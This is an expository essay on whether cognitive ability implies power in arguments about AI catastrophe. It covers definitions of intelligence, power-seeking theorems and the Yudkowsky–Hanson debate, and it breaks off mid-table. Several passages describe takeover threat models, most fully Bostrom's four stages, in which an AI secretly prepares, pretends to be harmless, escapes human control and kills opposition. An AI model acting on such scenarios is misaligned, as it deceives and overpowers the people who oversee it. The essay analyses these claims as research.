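# Is intelligence the same thing as power? Cognitive ability and the capacity to act on the world in arguments about AI catastrophe

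## The claim, its versions and its terms

Arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity, or permanently take control of the world from it, mostly concern machines that think better than people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) first posted *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers, in June 2022. It reduces the case to two lines: people will probably soon build AIs far smarter than themselves, and that seems very dangerous.

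The step between those two lines, from "much smarter than humans" to "able to overpower humans", requires an argument that the first property brings the second. This is a separate question from when such systems will arrive and whether their goals will clash with human ones, and it has had less attention. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a critical survey of writing on AI risk, found a large literature on what advanced AI is and when to expect it, but comparatively little on how exactly it would lead to catastrophe, a part of the argument that writers often assert "without much detail".

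### Four claims

"Intelligence gives power" can mean at least four things. From the weakest to the strongest:

1. *Intelligence helps.* Other things equal, a more intelligent agent will gain more power than a less intelligent one.
2. *A modest start is enough.* With a large enough advantage in intelligence, an agent can overpower humanity even if it begins with very little, such as an internet connection.
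3. *Any start is enough.* The agent can do this from whatever position it begins in, including a sealed computer that nobody reads.
4. *Nothing is out of reach.* Enough intelligence gives an unlimited ability to act.

Almost nobody disputes that intelligence helps in gaining power, but that claim is too weak to support a conclusion about catastrophe. Literacy also helps in gaining power, and most literate people have very little power.

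The best-known writers worried about AI catastrophe usually make the modest-start claim. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently capable mind given "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" will easily work its way up to overpowering capabilities that no longer depend on human infrastructure. His standard example begins with internet access and some emails. He and Nate Soares think so little would be enough because an AI can use the computers, robots and DNA laboratories that people have already built, and so need not invent industry from scratch. They make this argument in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies, makes a similar claim that a superintelligence with "only limited direct resources" could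 still steer human institutions wherever it needed them to go.

Others assert it with less confidence. According to AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us*, part of an introductory series, a superintelligence "may well" put together a winning plan. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, worries about AI powerful enough to make the defeat of all civilization "a real possibility". That is a much weaker claim than "will not find it difficult", and evidence that refutes the stronger claim may not refute the weaker one.

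Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) relies on a weaker assumption than the modest-start claim, because no single system has to go from an internet connection to world control. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asks whether unwanted power grabs by many AI systems that people have deliberately put to work could together permanently disempower nearly everyone.

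No well-known text quite states that any start is enough, though some lean that way. Yudkowsky remarks in an aside in *AGI Ruin* that merely producing outputs that humans look at is probably sufficient for a much smarter system to get free. That still requires a human reader. He and Soares point out that people "started out naked on the savannah" and bootstrapped their way to a technological civilization, and they think a superintelligence could do its own bootstrapping without much trouble, "particularly if" it inherits an industrial base. The word "particularly" suggests that they would hold this view even without one. *How powerful would a superintelligence become?*, an explainer for newcomers, instead treats control of resources as a separate factor in power, which could range from nothing, inside a box, to an entire automated economy.

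The unlimited claim appears mainly in critics' descriptions of their opponents. The clearest case is the psychologist Steven Pinker. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he attacks the idea of intelligence as "a boundless continuum of potency" and the image of an AI with godlike omniscience and omnipotence, but in that passage he names nobody who believes in either. Insiders make the complaint too. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson write in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that people "often implicitly" assume practically unbounded power. One commenter objected that they had merged the idea that there is ample room above human ability, which he accepted, with the idea that a superintelligence would know everything, which he did not.

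The texts mostly support that reader. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, a reference entry that Yudkowsky and others edited, states that a superintelligence "is not omnipotent" and cannot obtain every describable outcome. It compares this to a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is still far too hot for a flame-retardant jumpsuit to protect anyone. *AGI Ruin* grants that there are theoretical upper bounds on learning from evidence, but puts them very high. An unsigned explainer, *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible*, comes closest to asserting unlimited power, since it gives the laws of physics as "the only hard limit". That is still a limit, but it leaves out time, materials and other people's resistance, which most critics care about more.

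So a critic who refutes omnipotence refutes a claim that almost nobody defends in print. Pinker's better argument, in the same essay, is that without human cooperation an AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". This challenges the modest-start claim, and two other arguments do too. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel holds that power comes mostly from authority and trust, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power in *AI as Normal Technology*.

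Defenders make their own mistake, often arguing for the weakest claim and then concluding a stronger one. AISafety.info says humans have power over chimpanzees because humans are smarter, and within a few sentences concludes that a superintelligence would win against humans "for similar reasons". Yudkowsky makes a related appeal to humanity's rise in MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*. Carlsmith, who shares the worry, calls the chimpanzee argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them.

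"Doomer" is an informal and often hostile label for people who think an AI catastrophe is likely, and it suggests that their view comes from temperament. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Richard Hanania calls the position he has come to doubt "AI doomerism" and calls Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson "anti-doomers". The label doesn't reliably indicate what someone believes about intelligence and power. Someone can fully accept the modest-start claim and remain optimistic because they expect the machines to be friendly. It is also unclear whether the label fits Carlsmith, who put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent and later at more than 10.

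### A prisoner and a minister

Much of the disagreement comes from writers using the same words for cognitive ability and for the capacity to act on the world. A brilliant woman in prison can have less power than a mediocre government minister. She learns languages from a dictionary, reads the guards' moods and plans many steps ahead. He forgets his briefings and signs most of what his staff give him, but his signature gets bridges built.

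*Intelligence*, or cognitive capability, is how well a system learns, predicts, reasons and plans, regardless of what it owns or is allowed to do. The prisoner has more of it than the minister. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the word for whatever separates humans from mice, and they include charisma because it is also the work of a brain. The prisoner's ability to persuade a guard therefore counts as intelligence, but having a guard within earshot does not. Carlsmith also uses the term narrowly, to mean being better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and explicitly leaves out "achieving objectives".

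*Power* is the ability to bring about chosen changes in the world, given one's actual position. Here the minister is far ahead.

*Agency* is choosing and carrying out actions in pursuit of a goal, over many steps, without being told each step. A prisoner who solves puzzles the warden slides under her door shows intelligence but not much agency. If she spends two years befriending a guard to get out, she shows both. Agency separates the feared catastrophe from an ordinary accident. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

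*Resources* are what action needs besides thought: money, machines, energy, materials, time, helpers. The minister has a budget and a department, and the prisoner has a pencil and plenty of time. This category is easy to overlook with AI, because some of what passes for superior intelligence comes from the number of copies running. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that an operator can copy a trained AI onto as many computers as are available, and they put the number of copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 running at once in August 2025 at around 200,000. Copies are helpers that need machines to run on, so a system confined to one computer lacks them, however clever it is.

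*Access* means the channels through which a system can act, such as tools, accounts, networks and equipment. The prisoner's access may be one phone call a week, and an AI system's may be a chat window, a web browser or the controls of a laboratory robot.

*Delegated authority* is power that people or institutions give someone and can in principle take back. Nearly all of the minister's power is of this kind. If the prime minister dismisses him, his signature no longer gets anything built. The essay *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* describes power as "a partially non-transferable asset". The prisoner, for example, would not gain the minister's authority by stealing his pen. She might do better to write him such useful letters that he starts signing whatever she drafts. She would then be making the decisions, though he would still hold the authority.

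A *superintelligence* is a system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive field. The mathematician I. J. Good used the term "ultraintelligent machine" for the same idea. Arbital's demanding test is that a human should not be able to think of a plan that, as far as anyone can see, would serve the system's goals better than the one it chose. A superintelligence cannot always win; for example, in tic-tac-toe played by the rules, even perfect play will only draw against a careful child.

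If intelligence helps, a brilliant prisoner will do better than a dull one in the same cell. On the modest-start claim, a brilliant enough prisoner with a phone line ends up running the country, even though the government tries to stop her. On the any-start claim, she does this from solitary confinement, with no phone and no guard to talk to. If nothing is out of reach, she can also walk through the wall.

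The story with the phone line sounds absurd when it is told about a human being. Defenders of the modest-start claim can reply that the prisoner is no superintelligence, and that the gap between her and the minister is tiny compared with the one they have in mind. This is fair, so the example can separate the concepts but can't settle the dispute. But the reply also shows that people state the claim too loosely. "Sufficiently high" intelligence has no fixed level, so defenders can answer any obstacle a critic names by saying that a still smarter system would get round it. The claim becomes testable only once somebody specifies how much smarter the system is, how long it has, and how alert its opponents are.

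The "modest start" needs the same treatment. A system that starts with only an internet connection owns almost nothing, but it can reach banks, badly secured computers, companies that make DNA to order and millions of people who will do a job for money. A system that could communicate only with its overseers would start from a very different position.

### What depends on the answer

*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* states the disputed step as a separate premise. It concerns "STEM-level AGI", roughly, general AI that can do science and engineering as people do. One premise is that such systems will not value human survival unless researchers make a breakthrough, and another is that systems which do not value it will want to kill everyone if they can. The disputed step is the premise labelled "High Early Capabilities", which is that developers will scale these systems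 up until they are able to kill all humans if they want to. Carlsmith likewise makes the full disempowerment of humanity a separate premise, one of six, but part of the step is already in his first, which defines advanced capability by tasks that "grant significant power in today's world", such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion.

If the step from intelligence to power fails, superintelligence alone does not imply catastrophe. Even if every other premise were true, a hostile system far smarter than any person could remain confined. The danger would then depend on what people gave it, such as bank accounts, laboratory equipment and legal powers, which they can count and limit in a way that they cannot limit intelligence. The world would still not be safe, because government ministers may all hand their work to the system if it does the work better. People may also use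 an obedient system against one another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research institute Forethought, lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate risk from takeover by the AI itself.

If the modest-start claim holds, withholding resources gives little protection. A company could keep its system away from money, robots and weapons and still lose control through the one channel it had to leave open for the system to be useful. Safety would then depend on giving the system the right goals, or on not building it. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that developers must get those goals right on the "first critical try", because nobody would survive a failure and be able to learn from it.

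Many cases fall between these. Restrictions that contain a slightly superhuman system for years might contain a vastly superhuman one for only an afternoon, and *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, says that strong superiority on just one or two dimensions "may suffice for a decisive advantage". How much protection restrictions give depends on how steeply power rises with intelligence and where it stops rising.

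Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so all the evidence is indirect. Some of it is conceptual and concerns whether power follows from the definition of intelligence, and whether the steps in the causal arguments and written scenarios fit together. Mathematics and physics set limits on what better thinking can do. Human history and data on how intelligence relates to life outcomes show how much differences in intelligence have mattered so far among people, who all have roughly the same brain. Controlled tests measure how far skill makes up for a material handicap, as in chess, and how well AI systems persuade people, forecast events and help with laboratory work. Other evidence comes from what AI systems have accomplished when given tools and allowed to act.

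## Does power follow from the definition of intelligence?

One common definition of intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Power seems to follow from this definition, since a being with a great deal of that ability would get most of what it wanted. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes offering this definition to someone who replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the objection, writing that he had basically defined intelligence as power and that, by this standard, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

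If "intelligence" and "power" mean the same thing, then "a superintelligence would be powerful" is true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried". We can't learn from it what a very clever machine on an office server could do.

Patel thinks a narrower definition of intelligence, as the skill with abstract concepts that physicists have, fails too. The most powerful people plainly don't have the most of this skill, and he suspects that extreme power correlates more closely with height, though he gives no figures. This is an empirical guess that could be tested against records of people in high office but not settled by a definition.

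Patel himself thinks power comes mostly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to work with you. Trump can do a great deal because he has authority from the US government, which hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. Patel blames games such as Go and Diplomacy for the contrary intuition, because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning in isolation. He does think intelligence matters a lot for whole societies. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. So Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than one AI to outthink the world. He accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, but doubts that training AI systems to write code will produce them.

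Some of his readers thought he had concluded too much from the example. One asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence can matter a great deal even if the most powerful people are not the cleverest, just as height matters in basketball even though professional players are not the tallest people alive. Charisma, desire for power and willingness to take risks also matter. Another reader thought ten extra IQ points would have made Trump worse at winning power, because he would have started pausing to think on television.

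A more serious reply was that comparisons between people can't tell us much about superintelligence. People differ relatively little in intelligence, so each needs the cooperation of others, while an AI could give parts of a task to copies of itself. In a long response to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader imagines thousands of cooperating copies that each combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. Among humans, the reader argues, those abilities belong to different people, and power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the rest.

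This is a good objection to treating Trevithick as a model for AI, but somebody owns the computers the copies would run on. Another reader predicted that intelligence and power would be tightly linked in AI, because the institutions that make these systems smarter also put them to work in the economy, government and defence. That prediction may well be right, and it fits Patel's account, since institutions would be giving the systems their power.

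### An average over many worlds

The definition Patel offered in conversation closely resembles one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers who later held senior posts at Google DeepMind. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one informal definition: an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different kinds of environment. Legg and Hutter then stated this definition mathematically, and that version works much better for the case of Stalin than the verbal one.

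In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, somebody tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a right guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

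Their measure adds up the agent's results over every environment of this kind:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, based on the same history. The goal belongs to μ, because μ determines what earns a reward.
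- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total never exceeds 1.
- E is the set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer program could work out.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
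- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. Each additional bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 30.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which they call the agent's universal intelligence.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it is superb in one environment that has little weight and useless in nearly all the others. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and always picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general.

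Scoring Stalin this way would require separating his policy, π, from his environment, μ. The policy is his way of choosing actions, while the environment includes the Communist Party, the secret police and the Red Army. The measure would then score that policy in every environment, including a great many in which he has no party and no police. The one history in which he ruled the Soviet Union would add very little to his total. The measure also ranks the prisoner and the minister of the previous section correctly, because it scores each of them in both the cell and the ministry.

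So the objection doesn't apply to the formal definition. The spoken one is open to it because people naturally judge what someone can do from the position that person actually holds. One of the definitions Legg and Hutter collected, by the computer scientist John McCarthy, avoids the problem without mathematics. He called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The computational part includes Stalin's gift for committee intrigue but not his tanks.

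Legg and Hutter say explicitly that intelligent agents can fail and unintelligent ones can succeed. In one thought experiment, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to them one at a time, asking "Yes or No?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say yes every time, but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and live. "Yes" was still the more intelligent answer, given what the player knew. In another of their examples, the environment is extremely complicated but gives the highest reward whatever the agent does, so doing nothing is a perfect strategy.

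But a measure that ignores success in one lucky position is also a poor guide to success in any particular position. The actual world is a single environment, and presumably a complex one to which the formula gives a minute weight. An agent could therefore score close to the maximum and still fail completely here. A defender can fairly answer that an agent that does well nearly everywhere will probably do well here too. Hutter has also proved that AIXI eventually reaches optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can. That is a strong result, but "optimal" means the best that any agent could do from the same position, and a program sealed inside a box may be unable to achieve anything.

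The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that using a different reference computer can change which of two agents ranks higher, though they expect the effect to be small for very intelligent agents. We can't use a ranking that depends even slightly on such a convention to determine which of two rivals would win a real conflict.

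### Dividing by resources

In 2008, Yudkowsky separated intelligence from power by another route. He began with optimization power, which he defines in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He ranks all the possible outcomes by how much the agent likes them, then finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one it got. The smaller the fraction, the more impressive the result. If only one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good, the agent has hit a ten-bit target, because halving 1,024 ten times gives 1.

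Defining intelligence as optimization power alone has the same trouble with Stalin, because rich and powerful people can hit very small targets by paying or ordering others to do it. The economist Robin Hanson asked at the time how Yudkowsky would distinguish intelligence from wealth and power. Yudkowsky answered the next day, in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), that measuring intelligence requires dividing optimization power by the resources used. He therefore defined intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains. Stalin looks far less intelligent by this measure, because his results took the labour of a whole country.

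In the same essay Yudkowsky accepted that the wealthier of two equally intelligent opponents will usually win, a consequence his critics rarely mention. He also discussed the old taunt that a tiger can eat you however smart you are. He agreed that someone thrown naked into a pit with a tiger, with no time to prepare, may be in trouble. But a person who gets out of the pit, he argued, can come back with a tank or a piece of poisoned meat, and the tiger cannot defend itself against either. This claim about what a mind can do with some time and materials may be true, and it is central to the modest-start claim, but Yudkowsky did not derive it from his definition.

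Hanson objected that dividing by resources makes little sense, because resources come in many kinds with no common unit. He suggested a production function, an equation economists use to relate an output to each of its inputs. One can then hold the other inputs fixed and calculate how much more output a little more of one input would bring. When that input is cognitive capability, this calculation gives the *returns to intelligence*, which is how much more an agent can achieve for each further gain in capability.

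In his reply, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky concedes that his division was "handwaving" and falls back on a partial ordering. Of two minds with the same resources, the one that gets better results is more intelligent, but if their resources differ, there may be no fact about which is more intelligent. He also doubts Hanson's equation. Market prices can make unlike inputs comparable, but only by relying on the judgement of whoever sets the prices. And the market value of a higher IQ shows only what differences among humans are worth, since, as he points out, nobody would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund.

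Yudkowsky disagrees with Legg and Hutter about how a definition of intelligence should treat computing power. Legg and Hutter think that putting resource limits into the definition is "either superfluous, or wrong". They say a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person merely because its brain is smaller. If a company moves its AI to ten times as many computers and the results improve, the system has become more intelligent by Legg and Hutter's measure, but by Yudkowsky's it may only have gained computing power.

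One of Yudkowsky's early readers proposed separating intelligence from wealth by moving the agent somewhere else. Whatever goes with it is intelligence, and whatever stays behind is wealth. This test works well for people, who carry their brains with them, but less well for a program on rented machines, since the machines' owner can take back most of what the program thinks with. Anyone who claims that "enough intelligence" would overpower humanity should therefore say whether the hardware is part of the intelligence or something the system has to obtain.

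### Measuring a position

Mathematicians can also start from the other side and measure how much power a position offers, whoever happens to occupy it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, a view that some philosophers also hold. To find the power of a position, they draw a goal at random, work out how well a perfect player starting from there could do at it, and average the result over all the goals that might have come up. In symbols:

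POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over goals R, of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the position, and R is a goal, expressed as a reward for being in each position. V*(s) is the highest expected total reward that any strategy can collect from s onwards. The discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes each step count for less than the one before it. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for the starting position, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

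"Empowerment", an older measure from information theory, leaves out goals. It is the amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can send to its later observations. More loosely, it is how much difference the agent can make to what it will see. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment depends only on how many distinguishable results the agent can choose between. One possible result gives zero bits, two give one bit and four give two.

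A small example separates the contribution of the position from that of the chooser. Suppose each outcome has a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Position A offers one outcome, and position B offers a choice of three. A perfect chooser at B always takes the best of the three. The chance that all three values fall below some number x is x × x × x, so the best of them averages 3/4. In general, the best of n outcomes averages n/(n + 1). Someone at B who notices only two of the three options and takes the better one averages 2/3.

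| | Position A (one outcome) | Position B (three outcomes) |
|---|---|---|
| Random chooser | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Notices only two of B's options | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Perfect chooser | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Skill makes no difference at A. The middling chooser at B does better on average than the perfect one at A, just as a mediocre minister can do better than a brilliant prisoner. The figures match those of Turner and colleagues, who calculate a POWER of 1/2 for a dead end and 2/3 for a position where the agent can either stay or leave permanently. Empowerment, the other measure, is zero at A and about 1.6 bits at B.

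The example also supports the other side. The random chooser gains nothing by moving from A to B, so more options don't help someone who can't tell them apart. Skill also helps more when there are more options. With 99 outcomes, a perfect chooser averages 0.99 and a random one still averages 0.50, so the gap between them is almost twice as large as at B. An institution that gives an AI system more actions to choose from therefore makes the system's intelligence more valuable. But the gains shrink as options are added, and going from 9 options to 99 raises the perfect chooser's average only from 0.90 to 0.99.

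Anyone who believes the modest-start claim will object that real positions are rarely like A, because a clever prisoner may find a loose bar in the window. But in that case her cell always had outcomes beyond the wall, and duller prisoners failed to see them. POWER accounts for this because V* includes everything that a perfect player could eventually reach, however obscure the route. A cell with an unnoticed flaw can therefore have high POWER even if every inmate so far has died in it.

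POWER therefore measures what a position would offer an ideal occupant. The ideal occupant also has to know how the world will respond to each action, which no actual prisoner knows on arrival. What a real agent can do depends on both the position and how far the agent falls short of that ideal.

Both measures can rank trivial control above important control. A cell with ten light switches allows 1,024 patterns of light, or ten bits of empowerment, while a minister who can only approve or reject a bridge has one bit. POWER has the same problem if every pattern of lights gets its own random value, but the person using it can choose a set of goals in which the lights hardly count. This freedom can also produce odd results. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal considered is to be in a dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. Any figure for power therefore depends on a view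 about which goals are worth counting.

Their main theorem shows that in environments with certain symmetries, including many in which someone can shut the agent down, most goals make it optimal to keep options open and move towards positions with more of them. They use optimal strategies as a formal stand-in for highly intelligent agents, and leave it to later work to extend the result to real, trained systems. The theorem gives a reason to expect such an agent to seek power wherever there is a route to it, but it doesn't show that there is a route, and there is none from position A.

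### Does the argument use the word in two senses?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a different objection in 2021. They reduced the argument for existential risk from AI to two premises and argued that "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis.

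Müller and Cannon argue that the first premise concerns *general* intelligence, meaning all human cognitive abilities at a human level or above, while the second concerns *instrumental* intelligence, meaning skill in pursuing whatever goal one has. A machine that exceeds people in every cognitive field would also exceed them in ethical reasoning, so it could work out that turning everyone into paperclips is wrong. Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligence built to win at Go. Writers on AI risk readily suppose that it would realize that it cannot win while switched off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realize that killing people is bad. They also consider versions of the argument that use a single sense of "intelligence" throughout, and tentatively conclude that neither works.

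The mathematician Olle Häggström defends the argument in his reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He holds that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, and can hardly think of an aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal. The Go machine can consider the statement that killing people has negative utility. But if "utility" means games won, the statement is false, and a more intelligent machine is less likely to believe it. If "utility" means the happiness of all sentient beings, the machine can agree that the statement is true and carry on, because its goal is to win at Go.

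The machine would rarely have a reason to change its goal, because it can only judge a new goal by its present one. A machine built to make paperclips would switch to protecting ecosystems only if that produced more paperclips, which it nearly always wouldn't. Häggström constructs an exception in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it comes across, but offers to maintain a mountain of paperclips if the machine changes its goal. The machine agrees because doing so preserves more paperclips.

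He acknowledges that his reply would fail if three contested philosophical doctrines were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that whoever knows them must act on them. He doubts that all three are true, and argues that the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. On the narrow issue of goals, his argument seems stronger, because he explains step by step why the machine would keep its goal, while Müller and Cannon have to assume that it would be motivated by a standard nobody has given it.

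But neither side says much about the other half of the first premise, that the machine "would be out of human control". Häggström traces this claim to Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and concluded that people should "therefore" expect them to take control. Häggström's own support for this step is brief. He writes that a high enough level of instrumental intelligence is just what the AI needs to fill the world with paperclips, "because achieving goals is exactly what instrumental intelligence is defined to be good at".

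Patel's critic objected to this same step. Müller and Cannon illustrate instrumental intelligence with two definitions, but neither supports Häggström's inference from intelligence to power. On Legg and Hutter's definition, a high score means doing well on average over a vast range of environments, which doesn't guarantee doing well in ours. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that, roughly, an entity is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. Taken literally, this definition again makes Stalin highly intelligent because his power helped him get what he wanted. It also makes the prisoner stupid if her best escape plan has one chance in fifty of working, even if nobody could devise a better one. Häggström may still be right that a superintelligence would escape human control, but he would have to argue for it from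 facts about the world.

### What the definitions leave open

The weakest of the four claims, that intelligence helps, is nearly true by definition. Someone who chooses better will do at least as well on average as someone who chooses worse from the same position. The claim still needs the qualification "other things equal", because other people react to intelligence. Guards who know that a prisoner is brilliant will watch her more closely, so she is no longer in the same position as a less intelligent prisoner.

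The claim that any start is enough is not true by definition, because position A involves no contradiction. Someone who believes the claim has to show that no real position resembles A, and whether one does is a question of physics and engineering.

The modest-start claim depends on how much a perfect player could achieve from an internet connection when people may notice, refuse or shut it down. It also depends on how close an actual system could come to perfect play with the time, information and computing power available to it. No definition settles either question. Yudkowsky and Soares think the answer to both is "more than enough". Patel's emphasis on trust is a reason to doubt their first answer, because if people grant authority only after years of good conduct, even a perfect player has to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor, who define power as the ability to modify one's environment, are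 also sceptical about how much can be achieved by thinking better.

A critic might accept that the internet offers a route to almost anything but deny that any mind could find it in time. Whether the route exists and whether a mind could find it are separate questions, and evidence on one may have no bearing on the other. Poor security at banks and laboratories makes an internet connection a stronger starting position. Experiments on how well anyone can predict other people's reactions are relevant to how close to perfect play a mind could get.

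How much more intelligence can help also depends on how much room is left above human skill. At position B a perfect chooser averages 0.75, and more intelligence can't raise that average unless the position changes. Someone who already notices two of the three options gets two thirds of the possible improvement over random choice. In tic-tac-toe, a careful child already gets all of it. Nobody has worked out the best possible performance in politics, business or war, so nobody can say how far short of it the most capable people fall.

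## How intelligence is supposed to become power: the arguments and the written-out scenarios

Several writers have tried to describe how an AI could go from having an internet connection to controlling the world. Their accounts differ in how much intelligence the AI needs, and even more in who supplies its money, machines and helpers.

### One system that pulls ahead

Nick Bostrom gave the most influential account in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He picks out the abilities that would matter most in a bid for control and calls them "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, lists six of them and what an AI would use them for:

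- *Intelligence amplification*: improving its own mind.
- *Strategizing*: reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- *Social manipulation*: winning support and escaping human control.
- *Hacking*: taking over computers, money and infrastructure.
- *Technology research*: creating military force, surveillance or space transport.
- *Economic productivity*: earning money to spend on the rest.

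Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. An AI that hacks better than any living person therefore lacks the hacking superpower, unless it can also beat all the world's security engineers working together with their own tools. This definition makes the later steps of the argument easy to accept, since a system that out-earns the whole world economy is already powerful. The difficult step is acquiring the superpowers, and Bostrom relies on intelligence amplification for this. An AI that is very good at AI research could give itself the abilities it lacks, such as social skills.

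The takeover he describes has four stages. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. Second, it begins to do most of that work, and its abilities increase sharply. Third, it prepares in secret by making a long-term plan, pretending to be harmless and escaping human control if it has to. Fourth, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. The laboratory supplies its first resources, mainly computers and electricity. The AI gets the rest by earning them, stealing them or persuading people to provide them.

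One reader of the guide worried about an AI that traded shares so well that it gathered trillions of dollars. Another answered that people would close the stock markets and go back to signing paper on a trading floor rather than tolerate such dominance. Money in an account is useful only while other people agree to honour it, so a trading AI would have to spend it on computers, factories or loyal employees before they stopped agreeing.

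Bostrom also argues that a "wise singleton" would need only a low level of ability to take over much of the reachable universe, and that humanity already has that ability. Such an agent is patient, careful about threats to its existence, internally coordinated and free of opponents, and an AI that still has to deal with eight billion people is not yet in that position.

In a review that the guide quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom simply assumes a large gain in intelligence will bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence's relation to people with a man's relation to a mouse. Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that Bostrom uses three different conceptions of intelligence, including the ability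 to do most of the cognitive tasks humans can do and a quantity on a single scale.

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. One can describe an AI by a profile of many abilities, and the argument doesn't require every improvement in programming to bring a matching improvement in strategy or persuasion. This answers the complaint about measurement but not the elephant example, because an elephant also has a profile of many abilities.

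### Can one project outrun an economy?

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, who then wrote for the same blog, had already debated Bostrom's second stage at length in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design would also become better at improving it, so a small project could go from unremarkable to far ahead of everyone else in weeks or even hours. Hanson thought such a large lead very unlikely because he saw progress as mostly a huge number of small improvements, which firms make in different places and then sell, copy or steal. He also argued that a useful mind needs a great deal of detailed knowledge, which no single project could gather faster than the whole world could.

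Yudkowsky replied that AI projects don't trade parts of minds the way firms trade goods. A company can buy a better engine from a rival, but it may be unable to use part of one AI's thinking in an AI with a different design. If so, the leading project's improvements would stay within that project.

Much depends on the rates of growth. Suppose a project starts with one millionth of the rest of the world's productive capacity, and the rest of the world doubles its capacity every 20 years. To catch up, the project has to grow by a factor of a million relative to the rest of the world, or about 20 doublings.

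| The project doubles every | Time to match the rest of the world |
|---|---|
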